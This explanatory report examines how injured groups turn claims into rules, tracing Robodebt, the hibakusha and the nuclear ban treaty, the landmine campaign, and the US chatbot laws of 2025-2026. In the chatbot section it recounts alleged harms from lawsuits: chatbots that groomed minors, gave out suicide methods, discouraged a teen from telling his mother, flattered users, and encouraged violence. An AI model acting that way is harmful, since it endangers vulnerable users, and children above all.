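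Public outcry is the closest thing in the data to aggregation. It occurred in 9% of incidents, and affected users initiated it in fewer than a third of those. Lawsuits were more common, at 17%. Affected users sued in 84 incidents and affected non-users in 27, compared with 44 for advocacy groups and 23 for regulators. Yet Xiao and colleagues write that regulators and advocacy groups sued more often than the people affected. Both the counts and this claim are uncertain, because the model scored only 67% when tested on identifying who had started a lawsuit.

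The other figures are also approximate. Human coders agreed with one another on 93% of actions, but the model was tested against them on only 20 incidents for each kind of response. On compensation, it matched them in 16 of the 20.

The reliance on press reports probably matters more. The repository may omit confidential settlements, which would make compensation look rarer than it is. But it also omits everyone who never named an injury or whose complaints no journalist covered. These people are unlikely to have received much, so the share of all AI injuries that lead to a remedy or a rule is probably well below the share in the study.

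### Why claims stop early

The simplest reason to combine claims is cost. Few people will spend several thousand dollars to recover two thousand. A group can share the expense, but it may still lose most of its award to lawyers and funders, as the sub-postmasters did.

Many American companies also write arbitration clauses into their terms of service, which require users to take any dispute to a private arbitrator and often to give up the right to join a class action. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled that California could not refuse to enforce such waivers. The clauses make it harder to combine claims, because each user has to proceed alone, usually in private, and one user's win does not bind the company in the next case. Lawyers have sometimes responded by filing thousands of arbitration claims at once, which can push a company to settle because it must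 pay fees on each one. But this produces no public ruling. Someone who never accepted the terms, such as a woman depicted in a deepfake or a neighbour of a data centre, can usually still go to court.

Settlement can stop a claim even when the claimant has a strong case and can afford to continue. The legal scholar Marc Galanter explained why in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). He distinguished "one-shotters", who go to court once, from "repeat players", such as insurers and large companies, which fight many similar cases. A repeat player cares about the rule a case might produce as well as the money at stake. It can pay generously to settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win. Over time, published decisions will tend to favour it, even if every judge is fair.

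Someone who goes to court only once has little reason to refuse a settlement. She bears the whole cost of continuing the case, while a good precedent would mostly benefit strangers. If the settlement is confidential, those strangers may not learn that she had a claim. The families who sued Character.AI did make their allegations public before they agreed to settle.

A settlement does less damage to a shared claim when the important facts are already public or a judge has to approve the terms. The Horizon case settled too late to keep the evidence about the software out of a judgment. Australian law requires a court to approve class action settlements, so the government's admissions about Robodebt appear in a published decision.

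Claimants can also gain some of a repeat player's advantages by working through an organisation that expects to bring more cases, such as a union or a legal aid service. Its lawyers still have to put each client's interests first, so Victoria Legal Aid could hardly have asked Masterton to keep a debt that the government was willing to cancel. But it could find another client and sue again.

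## How survivors helped turn claims into weapons bans

Robodebt's victims could ask a court to enforce an existing Australian law, but the survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, known in Japanese as hibakusha, had no such law because no treaty banned the weapon. Japan gave up its citizens' claims against the United States in the peace treaty of 1951, so a few survivors sued the Japanese state instead. In 1963 a Tokyo court ruled that the bombings had broken international law but awarded the survivors nothing. The hibakusha needed a new rule, and states did not agree on one until 2017.

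### From silence to a movement

For nine years, many hibakusha, the survivors of the atomic bombings, could not name their injury. Masako Wada, who was a toddler in Nagasaki, is now a senior official of Nihon Hidankyo, the main survivors' organisation. Wada (2025) recounts in *Eighty Years After the Atomic Bomb Attacks* that an American general told reporters soon after the bombings that nobody was suffering from radiation, and the temporary relief stations then closed. The United States, which occupied Japan until 1952, severely restricted reporting on the damage. Many survivors died without knowing why. Others kept quiet about having been in Hiroshima or Nagasaki because they faced prejudice when they looked for work or a spouse. Neither the American nor the Japanese government gave survivors medical care.

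In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and fallout landed on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. One of them died that September. The boat's radioactive catch became known as "A-bomb tuna", and people who had never been near Hiroshima began to fear for their own health. More than 30 million people, about a third of the population, signed petitions for a ban on nuclear weapons. The petitions led to a world conference against the bombs in 1955, where hibakusha, the survivors of the atomic bombings, told their stories in public. The hibakusha found a national audience only after a much larger exposed group had organised.

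Hibakusha founded Nihon Hidankyo the following year to demand relief for survivors and the abolition of nuclear weapons. Its founding declaration combined these demands in a promise to save humanity through the lessons of their experience "while at the same time saving ourselves".

Japan first gave survivors relief, passing a law on their medical care in 1957 and later adding allowances. Refunds left most Robodebt victims with little to gain from a wider rule, but the survivors kept campaigning after they got relief, perhaps because the campaign's founders had tied relief to a weapons ban from the start, and perhaps because the relief remained incomplete. The government still does not compensate families for those who died. It also refused to accept that radiation had caused many survivors' later illnesses, and from 2003 about 300 of them sued over this and won most of the judgments.

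### From testimony to a treaty

Nihon Hidankyo sent delegations to the United Nations (UN) for decades, with little visible effect on the law. Its delegations also attended conferences on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons but in effect lets five keep them. Akira Kawasaki (2015), a Japanese disarmament campaigner, writes that people outside Japan often ignored the hibakusha. Some took the horrors the survivors described as a reason to acquire nuclear weapons, because they thought such a weapon should deter any attacker.

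Their prospects improved after 2010, when the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty to eliminate nuclear weapons. In 2012 Switzerland issued a statement about the humanitarian side of disarmament on behalf of 16 countries, and by April 2015 a later version had 159 supporters. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people. Hibakusha and survivors of nuclear tests testified there, alongside experts who predicted tens of millions of casualties, a disrupted climate and famine. The conferences concluded that no state or international body could deal with the resulting emergency.

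The chair of the Mexican conference then called for negotiations on a binding ban. Austria pledged to work to "fill the legal gap", and about 110 governments had endorsed the pledge by August 2015, according to Kawasaki.

In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted to open negotiations. Toshiki Fujimori, a Hiroshima survivor, spoke on the first day of the talks. In *Testimony by Fujimori Toshiki, Hiroshima Survivor* (2017), he told delegates that the treaty had to explicitly reflect the hibakusha's call, and that a new survivors' petition had gathered more than 1.72 million signatures. He also said he was heartbroken that Japan had voted against holding the talks.

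In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. Its preamble mentions the hibakusha by name and refers to their suffering. The treaty bans developing, testing, producing, possessing and using nuclear weapons, among other things, and requires help for victims and cleanup of contaminated land, as VietnamPlus explains in *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

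### The 2026 review conference

Seventy-five states had joined the treaty by its first review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026). Another 26 countries that had signed but not ratified the treaty attended, and 46 more came as observers. Neither Japan nor any NATO member was among them, Jiji Press reports in *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕*.

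The members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The declaration challenges what it calls "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" (English wording from Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). It also calls on nuclear-armed states, none of which attended, to keep their weapons under human control as AI enters command and early-warning systems.

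The members agreed on a UN-managed programme that will match affected communities with offers of help from governments, charities and others. They put off creating an international trust fund and set up a committee to work on it, so communities still depend on voluntary offers.

Survivors and their descendants spoke at the conference but had no vote. Nihon Hidankyo's secretary general, Jiro Hamasumi, 80, nearly missed the conference because of ill health, according to Jiji Press in *「今が瀬戸際」被団協が演説*. The session on victim assistance lasted a little over an hour. A working group reported first, then governments spoke, then non-governmental organisations, according to Kawasaki's *声を上げる世界の核被害者* (2026). The speakers included an Aboriginal Australian and a French Polynesian harmed by nuclear tests, Korean atomic bomb survivors, and children of Japanese survivors.

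Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), argued that the conference had influenced nuclear powers despite the boycott. The United Kingdom had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests a week earlier, and France had just widened its compensation for test victims. The conference may have contributed, but veterans and Polynesians had pressed those governments for years, so either decision might have come anyway. Both decisions also concern relief, and neither country has agreed to give up any warheads.

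### Landmine survivors and the Mine Ban Treaty

Landmine survivors got a treaty much faster. Human Rights Watch was one of six organisations that founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. In 1995 two Americans, Jerry White and Ken Rutherford, founded the Landmine Survivors Network. White had lost a leg to a mine while hiking in the Middle East as a student, and Rutherford had lost both legs to one while he was an aid worker in Somalia. Their network gave survivors their own organisation within a campaign that charities had started. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) summarises the latest monitoring of the ban.

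Governments first discussed landmines under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any state that wanted to keep its mines could block a ban. The talks ended in May 1996 with restrictions, such as a requirement that mines be detectable.

That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months and sign a complete ban. Only states that already accepted this goal had a reason to take part. They negotiated in Oslo under rules that let a two-thirds majority settle disputes, so no single state could block the text. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and did not sign when the others refused. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts.

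The treaty forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use anti-personnel mines. Each member must make violations a crime under its own law, so national courts can enforce the ban. The Landmine Survivors Network had lobbied for a clause on victims, and the final text requires states to help with victims' care, rehabilitation and return to work. But this duty applies only to states "in a position to do so", and each state largely decides whether it is.

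The ban on antipersonnel mines now binds 162 countries. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew in 2025 and 2026, the first members to do so. All five cited the growing threat from Russia, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. In a joint statement in March 2025, the Polish and Baltic defence ministers said their forces needed the freedom to use any weapon that might help defend NATO's eastern border. They also promised to keep protecting civilians in war. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

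Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. So in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, citing Russia's heavy use of mines. Human Rights Watch calls the suspension unlawful and says Ukraine has since produced and used mines.

People who live near the Russian border are also an exposed group. Mines might reduce their risk of invasion, so the ban could harm them in the way that a limit on medical AI could harm a patient. This supports giving them a say, which they had through their elected parliaments, but it doesn't show that the parliaments were right. Mines stay in the ground after a war, and some of the people they injure will have been born after the decision was made. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people worldwide in 2025. Where monitors could establish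 who the victims were, 84% were civilians and half were children.

### Why these campaigns could succeed

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink found that international campaigns work best on two kinds of issue. One is legal equality of opportunity, as in the campaigns against slavery and apartheid. The other is bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially when a short, clear chain of causes leads to someone who is responsible. A campaigner can explain torture in a sentence. To explain how a trade policy causes hunger, the campaigner has to trace its effects through prices, wages and harvests, and an opponent can dispute every step.

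Landmines fit this account well. When a child steps on a mine and loses a leg, the cause is obvious even without an expert, but it is often impossible to say who laid the mine, particularly years after a war. A survivor who sued for damages would have to identify the army responsible, while supporters of a ban have to show only that mines cause such injuries.

Nuclear weapons fit this pattern only in part. Everyone knew who had dropped the bombs and that the blast and fire had killed people. Linking radiation to a cancer decades later was much harder, because many hibakusha fell ill with diseases that other people also get. As in Hansson's leukaemia example, nobody could tell which cases the exposure had caused. The campaign for a ban did not have to settle the cause of each person's illness, because the visible injuries were enough to show what the weapon did. Individual claims for relief,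 however, went through years of argument over causes.

Keck and Sikkink also describe a "boomerang pattern", in which a group that cannot persuade its own government finds allies abroad to put pressure on it. Japan, which relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, opposed the treaty, so the hibakusha took their case to Austria, Mexico and other states that were willing to write it. Pressure from abroad has not yet been strong enough to change Japan's policy. The Japan Times reports that members of seven survivors' organisations in Hiroshima still collect signatures in the street every two months to urge Japan to join the treaty.

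Both campaigns also changed the question governments were discussing. Arms negotiators usually ask whether a weapon makes a state safer, a subject on which generals and defence ministries have most of the expertise. At the humanitarian conferences, delegates asked what the weapon does to people and whether anyone could help them afterwards. Survivors, doctors and relief workers know far more about this, so their evidence became central to the discussion.

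Landmine campaigners argued that mines were cruel and also had little military value, and a 1996 study commissioned by the Red Cross supported them. The argument about military value probably made it easier for armies to accept the ban, but it also made the ban depend on a judgement that could change, as it later did for states near Russia.

Moving the talks to another forum then stopped the weapon's defenders from blocking the text. When a forum works by consensus, the states with most to lose can weaken a rule until they accept it. Willing states can agree on a strict rule among themselves, but the states it would restrict most can refuse to join. Campaigners therefore had to choose between a weak rule that bound the main states possessing the weapon and a strong rule without them. Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have mostly taken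 place under the same convention that failed to produce a mine ban.

### How a cause gets taken up

Many severe harms never prompt an international campaign. In the 1990s, for example, guns killed far more people than landmines did, but no treaty bans guns. Keck and Sikkink's account partly explains why, but it mostly concerns campaigns that already existed.

Charli Carpenter, another political scientist, studied the earlier stage in *"Lost" Causes* (2014). She held focus groups with people who worked on human rights, arms control and humanitarian aid, and followed several small campaigns as they looked for support. One sought compensation for civilians whom armies had harmed in lawful attacks. She found that a few leading organisations, such as Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross, largely decide which causes the rest take seriously. Their staff care how bad a problem is, but they may reject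 even a severe one because it doesn't fit their organisation's existing work, because another group already covers it, or because of who is bringing it to them.

The people making these decisions usually act on behalf of victims, so a harmed group may have to persuade a charity before it can try to persuade a government. The charity answers to its donors and partners as well as to victims. Severity and a short causal chain can still matter, since a charity may well choose a cause because it will be easy to explain. But Carpenter's finding suggests that the lack of a campaign by a major organisation is poor evidence that an injury from AI is minor.

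### How much survivors caused

The nuclear case is the clearest evidence that testimony alone was not enough. By 2010, hibakusha had been speaking for more than 50 years without a ban on nuclear weapons. Their message hardly changed between 2010 and 2017, but the Red Cross, several governments and a well-organised international campaign all took up the issue. Their involvement seems the most likely explanation for the timing of the ban. Many non-nuclear governments also had their own reason to act, because they were frustrated that the nuclear powers had not disarmed as the Non-Proliferation Treaty required.

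Weapons bans do not always require organised survivors. States agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 without a comparable campaign by victims. Perhaps diplomats and doctors alone could also have achieved a nuclear ban, although they might have found it harder to keep the talks focused on the humanitarian question. The same governments had been hearing technical arguments about disarmament for decades.

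In the landmine campaign, survivors founded their own network three years after the charities began work, and Canada created the process that produced the treaty. Survivors' influence is easier to see in the text of the treaties. They had asked for help for victims, and both treaties provide for it, though in cautious language, whereas earlier arms treaties had concentrated on the weapons themselves. The Red Cross and other organisations wanted similar clauses, so survivors deserve some of the credit, but probably not all of it.

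Some people credit the hibakusha with helping to create a taboo against nuclear weapons, as well as a treaty. When Nihon Hidankyo won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024, the committee's chair called its role in establishing that taboo unique. Kawasaki argues that such a taboo, rather than fear of retaliation, explains why the United States did not use the bomb in Korea or Vietnam.

The Korean example doesn't fit well with a large role for the survivors' movement, because that war ended in 1953, a year before most hibakusha felt able to speak in public. Individual testimony may still have mattered, since some of their accounts had already reached Americans through John Hersey's *Hiroshima* (1946), which followed six survivors. Deterrence may also help explain why nuclear weapons weren't used again, especially once the Soviet Union had its own bombs. We may never know how much the hibakusha helped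 prevent another nuclear attack, because we can't observe how the Cold War would have gone without them.

Their direct testimony is also running out. Wada was not yet two when the bomb fell on Nagasaki and relies on what her mother told her. About 106,000 hibakusha were alive in March 2024, and between 6,000 and 10,000 die each year. Younger relatives and campaigners can preserve the survivors' accounts, but most will be speaking as proxies.

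### What a ban is worth without the main possessors

The two treaties are similarly binding on paper, but the Mine Ban Treaty has restricted far more behaviour. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and many of them had used or produced mines before joining. Nearly all members of the nuclear treaty had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Joining added some duties, such as helping victims and not hosting another state's weapons, but it required no current nuclear power to disarm.

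More than 12,000 nuclear warheads remain, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The ban treaty that the hibakusha helped bring about is legally binding, but it does not yet bind any country that has nuclear weapons.

Supporters reply that a ban can influence states that haven't joined it by making the weapon shameful. The chair of the Mexican conference argued that states have eliminated weapons after outlawing them. Chemical weapons are the best example, but the United States and Russia both joined the treaty that required them to destroy their stockpiles, so their disarmament shows only what a ban can do when the main possessors join.

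Landmines offer better evidence for the effect of shame. The United States never joined the ban, yet it used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after the Gulf War of 1991. Concern about its reputation may have contributed, though the country also had other weapons and fought few wars where mines would have helped much. The National reports that the latest monitoring lists the United States as a possible user again. The European withdrawals also suggest that shame has limited force, since those states left when they decided they needed mines for their own defence.

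A treaty on AI among willing states would face this problem more in restricting development than in restricting deployment. Only a few countries host the companies that train the most capable models. If 75 other countries banned such training, the ban would not directly affect the companies now doing it. But those 75 could forbid the sale or use of the resulting systems within their borders, and a company that wanted customers there would have to comply.

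## Bereaved families and the chatbot laws of 2025 and 2026

The hibakusha waited 72 years for a treaty. Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, sued Character.AI in October 2024, and California had a law on companion chatbots within a year. The parents who sued chatbot companies had some advantages over the hibakusha. They could name the company they blamed, they often had the conversations as evidence, and they could turn to state legislatures, which can act without waiting for other governments. But the technology industry had plenty of experience with state legislatures and helped draft many of the chatbot bills.

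### From the lawsuits to the Senate

Garcia alleges in her lawsuit that a Character.AI chatbot sexually groomed and exploited her son over an extended relationship. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's messages as free speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the messages as protected speech.

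Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods, offered to help write his suicide note and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. Besides damages, they asked for a court order requiring OpenAI to verify users' ages, refuse questions about methods of self-harm and warn users about psychological dependency. They therefore sought binding limits on ChatGPT from the start, whereas most Robodebt victims began by disputing their own debts.

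Cynthia Montoya of Thornton, Colorado, lost her 13-year-old daughter, Juliana Peralta, to suicide in November 2023. Police analysed Juliana's phone and found conversations with Character.AI's chatbots, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*. Without that discovery, Montoya might never have had a claim. She says the chatbots introduced sexual content that Juliana at first asked them to stop. She also told Denver7, in *Colorado parents and advocates say the AI chatbot bill doesn't do enough*, that Juliana had mentioned 52 times that she wanted to take her life and that the chatbot never gave her a crisis line.

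On 16 September 2025, Garcia, Matthew Raine (Adam's father) and a Texan mother who withheld her name testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Raine asked OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o, the model his son had used, if the company could not guarantee that ChatGPT was safe. A few hours earlier, OpenAI had promised to estimate users' ages and give parents more control. The company could keep that promise much faster than Congress could pass a law, but it could also abandon it.

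The January 2026 settlements with Character.AI covered both Garcia's case and the Montoyas'. They left the free-speech question without a final ruling, which may matter when companies challenge the new statutes. The settlements did not stop Montoya from testifying in Colorado's legislature two months later.

Other families continued to sue after the settlements. By September 2026 NPR had counted at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving children. One concerns Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in October 2025. His family alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot formed a relationship with him and encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google responded that AI models "are not perfect" and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. Most of the duties in the new state laws protect only children, so the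 laws would have done little for him.

### California's first law and its first veto

Garcia testified for SB 243 in July 2025 (*Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill that October. Besides the disclosure rule and the suicide protocol, it required companies to give users they knew to be minors a reminder every three hours to take a break, and to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. It also let people sue if a violation injured them.

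On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064. The final bill would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or doing several other harmful things. Newsom argued that this might amount to banning children from using such products. He had a point, because developers cannot show that a large language model will never produce a particular kind of message. A supporter could answer that a product that can't meet the standard shouldn't be available to children, and some of the bereaved parents would probably agree.

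Common Sense Media, which had backed AB 1064, then proposed a ballot measure on children and AI that would have gone directly to California's voters. OpenAI filed a rival proposal. In January 2026 the two agreed on a single measure, so OpenAI was helping to write a rule that might govern it while defending itself against the Raines' lawsuit. They did not go through with the measure, and by April the Legislature was considering the subject again. In CalChamber's letter *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a business coalition welcomed this and complained that the ballot proposals would have limited lawmakers' role.

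SB 243 had more influence outside California. NPR reports that chatbot bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon, Washington and other states largely followed it, and that consumer advocates consider it friendly to the industry. Garcia had helped to win a real limit, but companies could then offer other states a version of it as the most they should require.

### Adam's Law

SB 1119, the bill that became Adam's Law, brought together the legislators who wrote SB 243 and AB 1064. CalChamber's coalition called it an important step in the right direction but opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Buffy Wicks, one of the bill's three authors, said they had negotiated with stakeholders for months. The final version passed the state Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to Senator Steve Padilla's office. OpenAI publicly supported it on 10 September 2026, the day Newsom signed it, according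 to the Los Angeles Times.

Adam's Law requires a company to assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it, including physical and emotional harm to children and intrusions on their privacy, according to the text on GovBuddy. The company does this assessment itself and must "reasonably mitigate" the risks it finds. No regulator has to approve the chatbot, and the statute sets no level of risk above which the company must keep it off the market.

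The first independent audits are not due until January 2029. After that, a company needs an audit every two years and before releasing a modification that its own assessment shows to be riskier for children. The public will see only a high-level summary. The attorney general can obtain the full report "for cause" but must keep it confidential. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million, probably including Character.AI, which Garcia and Montoya sued, are exempt until 2032.

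A company must also have a protocol for children in crisis. If there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the company can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line, although Padilla's office describes the law as requiring notice to a parent. Some flexibility is reasonable, since telling a violent parent could endanger a child. Still, a company could comply without telling the parents of a child in Adam's position. If the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable.

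In such cases the company must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and may not delete the child's account in the meantime. This could help later families a great deal, because a parent who sues without the conversations has little chance of showing what the chatbot did. Montoya depended on what police could recover from a phone.

Besides the two-hour daily cap, the default settings limit each session to one hour and block push notifications to children. Also by default, the chatbot can't draw on a child's earlier conversations in new ones, with some exceptions for older teenagers. A parent needs a linked account to change these settings. A company that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone.

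Finally, the company must take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour towards children. The list includes expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, and discouraging a child from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern. The last closely matches what the Raines allege. But the law is weaker than AB 1064 because it requires only "reasonable measures", so a chatbot can do something on the list without its maker breaking the law.

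Children who suffer actual harm can sue if a company breaks the rules on crises, default settings or forbidden behaviour, and a parent can sue on a child's behalf. They can seek an injunction as well as damages, which gives a harmed family some power to enforce the limits. Only public prosecutors can act on a missing risk assessment or audit, and they can seek penalties of up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation. Because the right to sue belongs to the child, a bereaved mother who wants compensation for her own loss would still have to rely on other law, which the statute leaves in place.

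OpenAI may have supported Adam's Law because it expected the law to have little effect on its business. It had already introduced parental controls, and it may have preferred this law to another bill like AB 1064 or to a ballot measure that legislators could not easily amend. But a company accused of contributing to Adam's death could hardly oppose a bill named after him without damaging its reputation, so OpenAI's support is only slight evidence that the law is weak. The differences between Adam's Law and AB 1064 are better evidence of what the industry gained.

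### New York's forbidden features

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill without a dissenting vote in June 2026. The bill's sponsors developed it with the state's attorney general, Letitia James, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group that supported the bill. The Indian Express reports that, according to the head of Common Sense Media, Adam Raine's parents had met several lawmakers to press for protection from chatbots. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 28 October, during her campaign for re-election, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

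California mostly requires companies to take precautions, whereas New York forbids them to provide a minor with any of 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature. These include features that lead a chatbot to:

- suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions
- claim or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or act as an authority figure
- present outputs as its own opinions or make emotional appeals
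- flatter the user
- ask emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to the user
- produce sexually explicit material
- endorse or facilitate suicide, self-harm or unlawful drug use
- encourage the user to keep secrets, withdraw from other people or avoid getting help
- use health or other personal information from an earlier session
- pursue engagement in ways that override its safety guardrails

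A company must verify that a user is an adult before providing these features, and it can't just take the user's word for it. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. If a court counted each forbidden message separately, 40 messages to one child could cost a company $1 million. Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) reports that penalties could also include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. Families can complain to the attorney general, but enforcement is up to that office, so they have less power than families in California.

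The law doesn't define flattery, and several of its other terms are equally vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and forbidden behaviour begins. If a girl asks for help revising for an exam and the chatbot asks whether she is nervous, that might be an unlawful emotional question or just a polite one. Until a court decides, some cautious companies may make their chatbots colder than the legislature intended, and bolder ones may change nothing.

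MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) describes the state's 2026 session as a shift from regulating developers to regulating how people use AI. The chatbot law largely fits this description, but its engagement clause may be an exception because, as with parts of Adam's Law, the easiest way to comply might be to train the model differently. An order to destroy data might also cover training data. In both cases, the effect on development would depend on how the attorney general and the courts interpret the law.

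### Colorado's bill and the mother who opposed it

Montoya asked Colorado's lawmakers to make chatbots safer for children, but she thought the resulting law protected the companies. Before the 2026 session, a civic organisation alerted her to a draft bill. She told NPR that one of its sponsors, Representative Sean Camacho, promised her a chance to comment but that his office then went quiet for weeks. In February he and his co-sponsors introduced HB 26-1263 without her input.

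Healthier Colorado, a state health policy non-profit, had collaborated on the bill's text. A person with knowledge of the matter told NPR anonymously that Google had worked with the group on it. A Republican legislator, also anonymous, described turning down a Google lobbyist who was looking for a sponsor. Montoya adds that John Carson, the bill's Republican co-sponsor in the state Senate, told her that a technology lobbyist had approached him, though he wouldn't name the company. Carson did not respond to NPR. The evidence for Google's role therefore comes mostly from anonymous sources, but two of them describe it from different positions.

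The bill defined the chatbots it covered and listed exemptions. The list grew from six exemptions in February to eleven after amendments in the Colorado House, and a Senate committee added a twelfth. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project argues that ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude could claim to be exempt as products for developers or researchers. Google's Gemini might qualify for an exemption as part of a search engine.

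Camacho replied that the bill aimed to stop chatbots from forming intimate relationships with children, sexually grooming them or talking them into self-harm. He said lawmakers had to leave room for commercial uses such as insurance, theme parks and search engines. This is a fair defence of some of the exemptions. For example, the theme park exemption in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) covers only a chatbot that sticks to the subject of the park.

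The exemption for developers' products is more worrying because it contains no such condition. But it applies only to a product "primarily designed and marketed" for developers or researchers, and OpenAI would struggle to describe ChatGPT that way when it advertises the product to everyone. Connolly also says the law exempts chatbots built into social media platforms. The twelfth exemption, as worded in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, expressly does not apply to features of those platforms. The Senate later amended the bill again, so she may be describing a change it made then.

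Another dispute was over a change in wording. The original bill required "reasonable" measures to stop a chatbot from producing sexual content for minors, and Camacho replaced this with "technically feasible" ones, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment*. Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer who represented Montoya against Character.AI, objects that companies will decide what is feasible. The non-profit Healthier Colorado gives the opposite reading in *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026), arguing that the only question is whether the technology can do something, whatever it costs.

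If Healthier Colorado is right, the new wording is stricter than the old, because a company can often defend a "reasonable" measure by pointing to the cost of a better one. A court, not the company, would make the final decision. But the company would hold most of the evidence about what its system can do, so Marquez-Garrett's worry is still serious in practice.

Montoya testified against the bill at a committee hearing on 26 March, as did another mother, Mandi Furniss, and the National Parents Union. The state's parent-teacher association and its coalition against sexual assault testified in favour, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1263* (2026). People and groups speaking for children were therefore on both sides. The committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 3.

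She also had some influence on the text. Senator Kyle Mullica, who represents her district, cited Juliana's death when he proposed requiring chatbots to end sexual conversations with minors. The Senate adopted his amendment, which would apply even if the chatbot had started the conversation, according to the Miami Herald. But the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) mentions only a duty to stop in response to a user's prompt. If the final text is that narrow, it would not cover the kind of conversation Montoya says her daughter had.

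Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 29 May, and its main duties begin in January 2027. The attorney general can enforce them, and Healthier Colorado puts the penalty at $20,000 per violation, up from $1,000 in the original bill. Montoya told CBS News that she would keep campaigning for something stronger. She was only partly defeated, since the law does restrict what some chatbots can do to children. But on the exemptions, where the industry had the most at stake, the bill moved away from what she wanted as it went through the legislature.

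Her main complaint was that it contained "no duty of care". A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. She wanted companies to be responsible for how they develop a product as well as for what it does once children use it. None of the four state laws imposes a duty that broad.

### Congress and the state attorneys general

A dispute over the duty of care has also held up federal legislation. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms such as sexual exploitation and suicidal behaviour when designing features. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act, which instead requires reasonable policies and procedures to address such harms. The difference could decide a lawsuit, because a company with a sensible written policy and a dangerous product might comply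 with the House bill but violate the Senate's.

KOSA's main sponsors will not accept a bill without the duty. Senator Rand Paul opposes the duty because he thinks platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid liability. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports that he blocked an attempt to pass KOSA by unanimous consent shortly before the elections. The American Civil Liberties Union opposes both bills on free-speech grounds. KOSA dates from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and mainly targets social media, so even if it passes, people might still disagree about how far it covers chatbots.

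The GUARD Act came more directly from the parents' testimony. Josh Hawley, who had chaired the September 2025 hearing, introduced it with Richard Blumenthal six weeks later. It would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify users' ages, and make it a crime to offer a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct from minors or encourages suicide. It would limit deployment much more strictly than any of the state laws do.

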